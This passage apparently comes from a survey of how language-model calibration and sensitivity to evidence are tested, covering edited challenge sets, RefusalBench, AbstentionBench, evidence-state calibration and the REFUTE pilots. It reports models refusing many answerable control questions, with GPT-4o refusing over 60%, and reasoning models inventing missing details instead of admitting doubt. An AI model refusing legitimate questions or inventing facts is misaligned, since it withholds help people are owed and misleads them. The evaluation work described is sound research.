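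Without stated error rates, the builder knows at most the direction of the change, and even that can be doubtful if the model learned the answer in training. If the couple were famous, a model might have learned the wedding date, and it would be right to stay confident without the register. A flip would then be an edit that adds conflict, because the evidence would contradict what the model had learned. Schuster and colleagues wanted models to follow the supplied evidence even when the researchers had made it up. This is a reasonable rule for a test, but the prompt has to state it, because outside a test a reader may have good reason to distrust a passage. The builder can avoid conflicts with the training data by inventing the people and places.

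### Edits that look alike but need opposite answers

A model can also react to the form of an edit instead of its content. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, guard against this by making the same kind of edit in two versions. They took fact-checked claims about numbers, kept the evidence fixed and edited the number in the claim:

- Numbers become words. "12" turns into "twelve", which keeps a true claim true, or "fifteen", which makes it false.
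- Exact figures become approximate. "1,025 dollars" turns into "about 1000 dollars" or "about 1200 dollars".
- Single values become ranges. "25 percent" turns into "between 20 and 30 percent" or "between 30 and 40 percent".

Three further edits each produce only one version, which counts as false. They swap the number for a random one, put a minus sign before a percentage, or replace the digits with "#" signs. The researchers checked the edited claims by hand. They did not try to make false claims true, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting its number might leave another error.

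The ranges show why both versions are necessary. The table gives accuracy on claims that were true before the edit, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unedited (true) | Range excludes the figure (false) | Range contains the figure (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 93% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 91% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 75% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning off) scored highest of the four on the false ranges, but it also rejected more than half of the true ranges, so much of its success came from a tendency to call any range false. If the two versions count equally, it comes last with 69%, and GPT-5 leads with 83%.

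The true versions are also needed to judge a remedy. Aarnes and Setty found that most models did better on the false versions when the prompt included an example of each edit that makes a claim false. With these examples, Qwen3-32B (also without reasoning) improved from 80% to 89% on false ranges but fell from 62% to 44% on true ones. Its average got worse, which suggests that the examples mainly made it more likely to answer "false".

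The claims with covered numbers show how step 3 can go wrong. Without examples, no model got more than 26% of them right, because models tended to fill in the missing figure from the evidence and answer "true". But a claim that a company earned "#######" dollars is incomplete rather than false, and the best response would be that nobody can tell, which the test did not allow. The low scores therefore show that the models did not follow the researchers' convention of labelling such claims false. Examples of the convention raised Qwen3-32B's score from 16% to 68%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by only three points.

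### RefusalBench

RefusalBench applies most of the steps on a large scale and uses language models for nearly all the writing and checking. It tests whether a model given a question and one or more documents declines to answer when the documents are inadequate. Muhamed and colleagues defined 176 types of edit in six categories, each at three intensities. Low-intensity edits serve as controls. They introduce a slight flaw that a competent reader can resolve, so the model should still answer. After a medium- or high-intensity edit, the model should refuse and name the category of the problem.

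In one example, a passage mentions that the East India Company gained a foothold in India in 1611, and the question is when the East India Company took control of India. The edit shortens the name in the question to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so that "the company" could refer to either one. The example also shows how hard it is to find a question with a settled answer. The key gives 1611 for the original question, but gaining a foothold is different from taking control, so a careful reader might decline to answer the unedited version too.

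The researchers started from 100 questions with a single passage and 100 with ten passages each. Four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) wrote edits, and all four then judged every edit, including their own. An edit went into the pool only if all four approved it. The final sets have 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 multi-passage items.

Requiring approval from all four models was a weaker filter than it could have been, because some of them approved nearly every edit. On the single-passage set, GPT-4o and Nova Pro each approved more than 99% of the edits, regardless of their source, so the filtering depended almost entirely on the other two models. On the multi-passage set, Nova Pro approved 99% of its own edits, while Claude 4 Sonnet approved only 38% of them. Agreement between some pairs of verifiers was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where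 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such low agreement is expected when a verifier approves nearly everything, because its approval then provides hardly any information.

One expert judged 93.1% of 180 single-passage items valid, which the researchers report as "human agreement". The figure for the multi-passage set was 88.3%. If these rates hold for the full sets, about 110 single-passage items and 176 multi-passage items are faulty, so even a perfect model would probably lose some points.

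Using models to write the edits also affected the mix of flaws in the set. Contradictions and false premises were easy for models to write, but it was harder for them to create ambiguity or leave out a necessary fact without spoiling the item. False premises make up 35% of the multi-passage set and therefore carry the most weight in an overall score, while only 14 items are medium-intensity ambiguities.

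The table shows how often models answered when they should have refused, averaged over the models tested.

| Flaw | Example | Answered, one passage | Answered, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be either of two | 50% | 32% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12% | 44% |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 12% | 57% |
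| False premise | The question is about a division that does not exist | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong level of detail | Asks for a city's average income, given two salaries | 6% | 53% |
| Opinion instead of fact | Asks which painting is more beautiful, given their sizes | 10% | 33% |

With one passage, models usually noticed every kind of flaw except ambiguity. With ten, they answered more than half of the questions whose documents lacked a necessary fact. They also refused 34% of the low-intensity controls with one passage and 46% with ten, so many refusals reflect general caution. GPT-4o shows this most clearly. On the single-passage set, it answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, which would look excellent without the controls, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

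The headline scores are lower because a refusal counts only if the model names the right category. By this measure, Claude 4 Sonnet did best with one passage, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with ten, at 47.4%. Some of the lost points have little to do with overconfidence. In the single-passage set, when the documents had the wrong level of detail, models refused but gave missing information as the reason 82% of the time. Missing information is a fair description of the problem if, for example, a passage gives two salaries and the question is about a city's average income.

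Muhamed and colleagues also asked nine of the models for their confidence on the single-passage set. ECE ranged from 0.29 for Claude 4 Sonnet to 0.55 for GPT-4.1. The models reported the highest possible confidence for more than 73% of the responses, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%. ECE was lower for refusals (0.23 to 0.52) than for answers (0.41 to 0.58). Disputable category labels may account for part of the error on refusals, but they can't explain the larger error on answers.

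Larger models had higher refusal accuracy in the Llama and OLMo families but not in Qwen 1.5, where refusal accuracy stayed below 17% from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a better guide to the method than to how current models perform.

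The researchers recommend generating new items for every evaluation, so that models can't memorise the test. They prove that with m new items, the chance that the measured score is off by more than ε is at most

2 × e^(−2mε²).

For 1,600 items and an error of 5 points, this probability is less than one in a thousand. But the proof assumes independent items, and the 1,600 items come from only 100 questions. If all versions of a question always had the same result, m would be 100 and the formula would give no guarantee. The researchers also acknowledge that new edits don't stop a developer from training a model on the 176 edit types.

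### Machine-written edits can be too easy or wrong

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) tested the quality of such edits in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. They asked seven language models to make film reviews, news articles and sentence pairs harder to classify without changing the correct label, then gave the edited texts to small classifiers trained for each task.

On film reviews, GPT-4o's edits raised the classifier's accuracy from 93.4% to 95.4%, so the edited reviews were easier to classify than the originals. The expert-written reviews from Gardner and colleagues lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 84.8%. The comparison is uneven because the experts' edits generally changed the correct label, while the language models had to preserve it. Still, the results show that asking a model for difficult edits may not produce them.

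Lower accuracy doesn't prove that an edit is good either. On sentence pairs, edits by Llama 2 13B cut accuracy from 86% to 49%, but they also changed nearly half of the text. No person checked whether the old labels still applied, so some of the "errors" may have been correct answers to a changed question. The researchers also asked for edits that changed the label of a film review. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both succeeded more than 99% of the time, as judged by the classifier. But with the same simple prompt, GPT-4 changed about 23% of the text, while GPT-4o changed about 56%, which is too much to tell which change mattered.

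These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well follow such instructions better. People should still confirm the expected answer on a sample, and the builder should compare accuracy on the originals with accuracy on the control edits. If accuracy is clearly higher on the controls, the edits have added a clue.

### Items that don't need their evidence

A test can't measure sensitivity to evidence if models can answer without it. Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses from the original sentence pairs, without the premises. It still chose the right label out of three 69% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. This was partly because the sentence writers' word choices hinted at the label. "Sleeping" and "cat", for example, were common in contradictions but almost never appeared in hypotheses that followed from the premise.

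Pairing every claim once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it removes this shortcut, because a model that reads only the claim can't get more than 50% right. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the network on original and rewritten pairs together, its accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell to about chance.

Hiding the evidence shows whether a model can do without it. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, proposes a further check that shows whether a model's results depend on the evidence when it is there. The audit keeps each question and its correct label, but gives the question the evidence from another item. A wedding question might come with a passage about car sales. The measure is the loss of accuracy:

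ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with swapped evidence.

If a model gets 90% right with the correct evidence and 60% with swapped evidence, ΔEvi is 0.30. A ΔEvi near zero means the evidence made little or no difference to accuracy. Shao repeats the swap with eight random pairings in the main experiments and recommends at least 20.

The result also depends on the model used. On the original sentence pairs, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word had a ΔEvi of −0.01, which wrongly suggests that the premises are irrelevant. The classifier got this result because it can't compare two sentences, as the task requires. Four stronger models had values from 0.26 to 0.37. A value near zero is therefore a reason to repeat the test with a better model before concluding that the benchmark is flawed.

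Shao rebuilt a version of the question set HotpotQA, using a rule to assign labels based on question type, answer type and the number of supporting facts. Even with the three stronger models tested, ΔEvi was at most 0.002. A model that saw only the questions reached 97.5%, but 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so always giving that label would score 96.3%. With labels this uneven, we can't tell much from ΔEvi or the question-only score about whether the questions give away the answers, and the set is useless as a test of evidence either way.

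A swap can reveal problems that a search for shortcuts misses. Shao built an artificial set to show this. ΔEvi on this set was exactly zero, even though a predictor that used only information such as the question type reached 64% of the full system's accuracy, which seems to leave plenty for the evidence to contribute. Shao found no existing benchmark with this pattern.

On FEVER, the four stronger models had values from 0.63 to 0.68, so they clearly depended on the evidence. When the evidence was swapped, one of them chose "not enough information" for at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims. That is sensible, but it counts as an error because the audit keeps the old labels. It is also easy, since a model only has to detect that the passage is about something else. The FEVER-trained model in the study by Schuster and colleagues changed its verdict on only 56% of claims when the new evidence was about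 the same subject but stated a different fact. A benchmark can therefore pass the swap test even though models trained on it miss the small differences in evidence that a challenge set is meant to test.

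## How should confidence be scored across versions of the same question?

A challenge set produces several confidence values for each question, one per version of the evidence. Pooling them into one calibration score can hide the overconfidence the set was meant to detect. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with the evidence and 30% of the time without it, and reports 60% confidence in both cases. If the set has equal numbers of both versions, the model's pooled ECE is 0, even though it is underconfident by 30 points with the evidence and overconfident by 30 points without it.

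In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this kind of error grouping loss. It arises when cases with the same confidence have different chances of being right. The expected Brier score is the sum of a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. For the model above, these are 0, 0.09 and 0.15, for a total of 0.24. A model that reported 90% and 30% would score 0.15. Grouping loss is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true chance of success in each case, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues could estimate only a lower bound. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, especially under distribution shift. A challenge set makes grouping loss easier to measure because the builder knows which answers belong together.

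AUROC can miss the failure too. In the example it is 0.5, which would raise suspicion, but it is that low only because all the questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that half are easy (the model gets 98% right with the evidence and 82% without it) and half are hard (50% and 10%). If the model reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one, it is still perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.81, even though its confidence is the same with and without the evidence.

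### Evidence-state calibration

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define a stricter standard, which they call evidence-state calibration. It has two criteria:

1. Among all evidence states that receive confidence c, the average chance of a right answer is c.
2. Between any two evidence states of the same question, confidence changes by as much as the chance of a right answer.

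Checking these criteria requires a success probability for each evidence state, but a single answer is only right or wrong. The researchers therefore have the model answer ten times from each state and use the share of correct answers. Repeated sampling also estimates how far confidence should move when the builder knows only the direction. These estimates apply only to the model tested, because a model that has already learned a missing fact can succeed where another fails.

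Let c be the confidence and p the success probability in each state. For a question with m states, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (c − p)² = (c̄ − p̄)² + (1 / 2m²) Σ [(c_t − c_s) − (p_t − p_s)]².

The bars denote averages over the question's states, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of states s and t. The first part is the error in the question's average confidence. The second is the error within the question, which is zero only if every change in confidence matches the change in success. Averaging each part over all questions, with each question weighted by its number of states, gives the between-problem and within-problem error.

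The proof uses the fact that the mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, and that this variance is half the average squared difference between errors over all ordered pairs. The difference between two errors, (c_t − p_t) − (c_s − p_s), can be rearranged as (c_t − c_s) − (p_t − p_s), which is the gap between the change in c and the change in p.

The table applies the formula to models that are right 90% of the time with the evidence and 30% without it.

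| Confidence with evidence | Confidence without | Between-problem error | Within-problem error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.09 | 0.0625 |
| 90% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The second model is overconfident by 10 points in both states, but its confidence changes by the right amount between them. Subtracting 10 points would correct it, but subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the first model. A calibrated model can also have between-problem error, for instance if it gives its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

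One clinical case in the study shows both errors. A newborn vomits bile and has not passed stool, and the diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly 20% of the time from the history alone, 40% with either the physical examination or an X-ray added, and 100% with the biopsy added. Before any special training, its confidence was 96% from the history and 99% or more in the other states. Over the five published states, this gives a squared error of 0.25, of which 0.15 is error in the average and 0.10 is error within the case. Constant confidence would have given a within-case error of 0.11, so the model's confidence hardly responded to the evidence.

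Success rates from ten answers are rough. If the true rate is 60% in two states, the estimates will differ by 20 points or more about half the time, so a single pair is weak evidence. Over a whole test, the noise matters less. Li, Shung and Stadie calculate that even a perfect predictor would have an average squared error of 0.003 to 0.008 on their three datasets, while no method they tested had an error below 0.078.

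Brier scores are also lower against success rates than against single answers. The model that always reports 60% would score about 0.105 against success rates from ten answers and 0.24 against single answers. Readers therefore can't compare the two kinds of score directly.

### How the evidence states are built

Two of the datasets contain clinical cases. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. In MedQA, the cases are based on US medical licensing questions, and the model names the diagnosis in its own words. Li, Shung and Stadie divide each case into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests. Each state includes the history and a different subset of the remaining sections.

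The third dataset, MuSiQue, has questions that require three facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. In a chain question, the reader needs each fact to look for the next. For example, to answer a question about an arbitrator appointed by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia, the reader must identify the religion, then the convert, then the arbitrator. In a branching question, the first two facts are independent, and the reader combines them to find the third.

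The states show the question alone or with one, two or all three supporting paragraphs. When a state has only one or two, the researchers add distractors, which are related paragraphs that don't help, to bring the total to three. They also shuffle the paragraphs once per question and keep that order in every state. The number and position of the paragraphs therefore don't indicate how much useful evidence a model has. The clinical states have no such padding, so a model could gain some evidence sensitivity there just by being more confident when the record is longer.

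This study measures confidence before the model answers. The prompt asks whether the information is sufficient to answer correctly, and the model must reply with A (answer now) or S (seek more). The confidence score is the probability of A relative to S. On chain questions with only the first two supporting paragraphs, the untrained model's score averaged 71%, although only 6% of its answers were right. The model seems to have treated each relevant paragraph as progress, even though the answer was in the missing third.

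Measuring how often the model succeeds also avoids the assumption that it can answer correctly once it has all the evidence. One branching question asks when the party that Alaska usually supports took control of the body that sets the Senate's rules. Qwen3.5-9B got it right in none of ten attempts with the first two paragraphs, and in only two of ten with all three. Adding the decisive third paragraph lowered its confidence from 50% to 11%, although its success rate rose. A test that labelled the complete evidence "sufficient" would have counted the 11% as severe underconfidence, when it was only 9 points below the model's 20% success rate.

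### Measures of the change

The within-problem error can be hard to interpret on its own, so Li, Shung and Stadie also report simpler measures. The change correlation takes all pairs of states of the same question, ordered from less evidence to more, and correlates the change in confidence with the change in success. A model does not improve this score by raising its confidence by the same amount whenever it gets more text. The change error is the average absolute difference between the change in confidence and the change in success.

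Change error and correlation can rank the same two confidence scores differently. On MIMIC, Kimi K2.6's stated confidence had a smaller change error than its token-based confidence (0.182 against 0.333), but a lower correlation (0.247 against 0.320). Success changed by at most 10 points in about three quarters of the pairs, so a confidence that barely changed usually had a small error. Rescaling confidence can also change the correlation without adding any information. For Qwen3.8-27B on MuSiQue, Platt scaling raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.423 but left AUROC at 0.738, because it changed the distances between confidence values but not their order.

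Another approach checks calibration separately at each level of evidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a series of hints, for instance about a secret city. Its score groups answers by the share of hints revealed, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For the model that always reports 60%, this average gap is 0.30 instead of 0. The paper also measures how consistently confidence rises from hint to hint, but a model that became more confident with every message would get a perfect score.

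To test whether confidence was responding to the evidence or just to a longer conversation, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint with a placebo, such as a question about whether the hint is valid and the reply "Yes". In the city game, P(True) for Llama-3.1-8B rose by 11.8 points after the placebo and 9.7 after the real hint. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, it rose by 14.6 points after the placebo and 29.3 after the real hint. Much of these models' apparent response to evidence was therefore a response to a longer conversation. Across all models and methods in two games, 27 of 40 real hints changed average confidence by a statistically significant amount, and so did 18 of 40 placebos.

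### When the wording or the answer changes

Evidence is only one thing a test can vary. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, keep the question fixed and vary the prompt's wording or the answer. They use three tests:

- **Robustness** compares confidence across ten wordings of the instruction, using only those that lead to equivalent answers. The score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence.
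- **Stability** does the same for answers that differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest". These come from ten sampled answers to one prompt, from which the researchers take the largest group with the same meaning.
- **Sensitivity** compares the largest group with the smallest. It measures how much further apart confidence is between these groups than within the largest one.

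If a model answers "Paris" seven times with 80% confidence each time, and "Lyon" three times with 30% confidence each time, its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.5.

The tests should be used together, because a model that always reports the same confidence passes the first two perfectly. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, likewise requires probabilities to remain stable under rewording and to change when the evidence changes. The probabilities in that study were largely stable under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence still affected them, so a challenge set should include reordered controls as well as reworded ones.

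Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on four sets of factual questions, using 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows six of the methods on PopQA, averaged over the models.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Answer likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
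| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe on the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probe on the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every method looked robust and stable, but on this question set only P(True) and answer likelihood responded much when the meaning changed. On the other three question sets, the probe on the answer also responded, with sensitivities of 0.18 to 0.23. The sensitivity of stated confidence never exceeded 0.08, and that of the four methods left out of the table never exceeded 0.07.

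The last row has to be zero because its probe, called P(IK) for "I know", gives all ten sampled answers the same confidence, whatever they mean. The probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal state at the last token of the question, before any answer exists. Its good ECE and AUROC come from predicting which questions are hard. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor that uses only each question's difficulty, and it had an ECE of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and a sensitivity of 0.

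In the study by Li, Shung and Stadie, confidence also comes before the answer, so it would score zero here too, even if it followed the evidence perfectly. That would be a defect if the confidence were meant for choosing between two answers, but not if it were meant for deciding whether to answer or look for more evidence.

Low sensitivity is not always a failure either, because two different answers can both be wrong and should then get similar confidence. The sensitivity of P(True) was 0.35 when one answer was right and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both were right or both wrong. For stated confidence, the figures were nearly equal (0.089 and 0.084), which is stronger evidence than low sensitivity alone that stated confidence does not depend on the answer's content.

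The scores also depend on how widely a method spreads its confidence. Platt scaling narrowed the range of confidence values, which raised stability and cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04. More seriously, sensitivity does not account for whether the correct answer gets the higher confidence. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 3.3 70B stated 100% confidence in the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% in the right one, "concave", yet received the maximum sensitivity score of 1.

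### What a report on a paired test should contain

*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) tested each of 40 questions in four versions: with supporting evidence, with irrelevant passages added, with the support removed, and with a contradiction added. The main score is the share of questions on which a model handles all four versions correctly. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.8% of the answerable items correctly with either of two prompts. But it handled all four versions correctly on 50% of the questions with a plain prompt and only 15% with a prompt that told it to classify the evidence first.

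The prompts led to different results on 16 questions, and the plain prompt did better on 15 of them. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that differ, gives a probability of 0.0005 for a split at least this uneven if the prompts were equally good. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the results differed on one question, so the test could not separate the prompts. Deswal scored actions, not confidence. A paired test of confidence should report more:

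- The confidence signal, the exact request, and whether the model gave its confidence before or after answering. If it came after, readers also need to know how often the answer changed, because the two values may then refer to different answers.
- Accuracy and average confidence for each version separately, and the size and direction of the change in both. The control edits need the same figures.
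- The spread of the changes as well as their average. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of models that process images, no model's average confidence moved by more than 7.9 points between its first and second answer in any condition, although the answers changed a great deal. An average like that could mean that confidence hardly moved or that rises and falls cancelled out.
- The number of pairs with a readable confidence value in both versions. *Geometric Parrots* gives this count for each model and condition. It was above 97% for eight models but poor for two. If a model tends to leave out the number when it is unsure, the remaining pairs will make it look too confident.
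- The number of sampled answers behind each success rate, and the error that a perfect predictor would have with that many.
- The people who checked the items, and how often they agreed. Two annotators who could not see the labels agreed on the right action for 99.4% of the items in *EviScope*.
- Margins of error based on questions, not items. Deswal repeatedly drew random samples of whole questions, with all four versions of each, and recalculated the scores, since versions of the same question are not independent.

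## What happens to confidence when evidence is withheld?

When a model loses information it needs, its confidence should fall, and sometimes it should decline to answer. Suppose a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Any dose the chatbot named would be a guess, so it should ask for the weight.

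### Questions with missing context

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others lack context, including three sets that the researchers made from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. For example, a problem about a baker who has 40 loaves and sells 15 would become "How many loaves are left?" The test also includes the original problems as controls.

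The main score, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing also counts as abstaining. Across the 20 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Models were usually right when they abstained, unlike in RefusalBench, where many refusals were needless.

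Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Abstention dropped even on mathematics, where the training had raised accuracy. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer, and some invented the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

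Results from Tülu 3, an open model with a public copy from each stage of post-training, give some indication of the cause. Training on example conversations sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, although it improved abstention on most other kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, also reduced abstention. These results are more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than a comparison of finished models, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

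Recall measures whether a model abstains, not how confident it is. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, so some failures may only show that the models had not treated abstention as an option. Small differences between models also mean little, because the small model that classified responses as abstentions or not was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had checked.

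### Right answers from insufficient evidence

Abstaining is clearly the best response to the question about the dog, but many questions with missing evidence still have a right answer that a model might know or guess. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model with the question. They call the context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definitive answer. The answer need not be true, so a system can apply this definition without an answer key. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the larger datasets, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test items.

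Three of the tested models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered between 67% and 89% of questions correctly when the context was sufficient, depending on the model and dataset. When the context was insufficient, they still answered between 33% and 61% correctly.

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some came from knowledge learned in training. But models also correctly answered questions they had missed without any documents, because an incomplete document can supply the one fact a model lacks. For example, one question is which role an actress who starred in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model can answer if it learned about the sitcom's cast in training.

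A rule that a model must abstain whenever the context is insufficient would discard all these answers. On MuSiQue, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. The rule would therefore cost it

0.554 × 61.4% ≈ 34%

of all questions as right answers. It would prevent wrong answers on at most 21% of all questions, since that is the share on which GPT-4o had insufficient context and did not answer correctly. The rule would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

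The rule's downside also depends on the model, as results on the 115 human-labelled questions show. These questions were chosen to be difficult, and the context was insufficient for 52 of them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 32 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 10 | 38 | 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 18 | 29 | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 19 | 28 | 21% |
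| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 26 | 19% |

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, GPT-4o came out slightly ahead by answering, while the other four models would have scored higher by declining. Twenty answers are too few to establish GPT-4o's true accuracy, but the other models were clearly too willing to answer. Insufficient evidence is therefore a reason to lower confidence, and whether to abstain depends on how low that confidence should be. Evidence-state calibration follows the same principle.

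Joren and colleagues also report that adding documents made models less likely to abstain, and suggest that having any context may make models more confident. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. Declining is sensible there for a model that can't look anything up. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model that declined whenever they were insufficient would still decline only 22.6%. We can't infer much about overconfidence from the fall in the abstention rate unless we also know which questions the model answered.

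The sufficiency label was most useful when combined with other signals. Joren and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicted errors from the label and the language model's own confidence, and let the system decline to answer when the predicted risk of error was high. At most levels of abstention, this gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone. The improvement exceeded 10% for Gemma on part of HotpotQA, but the label did not improve Gemma's accuracy on MuSiQue.

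### When the whole paper is missing

Unlike these two studies, a pilot from November 2026 reports how much confidence changes when the evidence is withheld, and it used current models. BGPT's *Can AI read science honestly?* (2026) describes REFUTE, a set of tests of how well models judge scientific evidence. The pilot is version 4, which has 24 multiple-choice items from 10 scientific papers. Each item has four options and comes with a packet of evidence from the paper. BGPT, which extracts structured evidence from scientific papers, gave the items to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra Pro and Gemini 4 Neon, once with the packet and once without it. The models could not use tools.

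| | With the evidence | Without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 of 600 | 392 of 600 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 65% |
| Average stated confidence | 98% | 34% |

Accuracy fell by 35 points and confidence by 64. The models evidently detected that the evidence was missing, and on average they became underconfident by 31 points. Their confidence of 34% was not much higher than the 25% chance of guessing the right option, as would be expected if they had almost no information about the paper. The confidence scores may have understated how much the options revealed about the answer, or reflected how well the models could support an answer instead of how likely it was to be right.

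The items were too easy to answer without the paper. BGPT had decided to expand the pilot only if accuracy without the evidence was below 50%, but it was 65%. In two items that ask what would weaken a claim, the wording of the options reveals the answer, and every model got both right. Excluding them lowers accuracy without the evidence to 62%. On the two tasks that BGPT considers informative, reading a result and choosing a faithful summary, accuracy was 52% and 59%. Both figures are well above 34%, but BGPT does not report confidence for each task, so the models may have been less underconfident on either the easiest or the hardest items.

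Ten papers are also a small sample. BGPT gives a 95% interval of 24 to 43 points for the loss of accuracy, after accounting for correlation between items from the same paper. Even a loss of 43 points would leave accuracy at 57%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the underconfidence. Refusals and blank responses counted as wrong, which could only make the models look less accurate than their answers were.

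The average could still hide large differences between models. Grok 4.7 and Command A+ each got 9 of the 24 items right without the evidence, while Inkling 2 Small got 20. If all three reported about 34% confidence, the first two were nearly calibrated and the third was underconfident by about 50 points. BGPT warns against ranking the models by these scores, because 24 items can't distinguish a model that remembers the papers from one that guesses well.

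Shuffling the options left accuracy at 100%, so the models were not relying on an option's position. Hiding the numbers in the packet lowered accuracy only to 84%, so the models could answer most items without them. These two conditions cover 23 models because BGPT dropped two that kept running out of tokens before answering. One person wrote and checked all the packets, and nobody else tried the items without seeing the key.

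### Flaws that models detect but underrate

The same project found overconfidence when the evidence was present but might be flawed. REFUTE version 3 includes 74 calibration items that ask a model for the probability that a study is sound. About half of the studies are flawed, so the probabilities should average about 50%. BGPT tested five leading models on these items in November 2026, and most gave probabilities of about 70% or higher.

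| Model | Telling flawed from sound studies | AUROC on calibration items | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra Pro | 97% | 0.82 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92% | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Qwen4 Max | 82% | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Command A+ | 76% | 0.69 | 0 |

Brier skill is the improvement in Brier score over a constant guess. BGPT shows a score of 0 for models that matched this guess or did worse. GPT-6.2 Astra Pro was the best of the five models at detecting flawed studies, but by this measure its probabilities were no more useful than answering 50% every time.

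A model can be good at one task and bad at the other if it puts studies in the right order but places all of them too high. Suppose it gives 95% to every sound study and 75% to every flawed one. Its AUROC is 1, but its Brier score is

0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.75² ≈ 0.28,

which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Lowering the probabilities for flawed studies would fix this without any improvement in the model's ability to find flaws.

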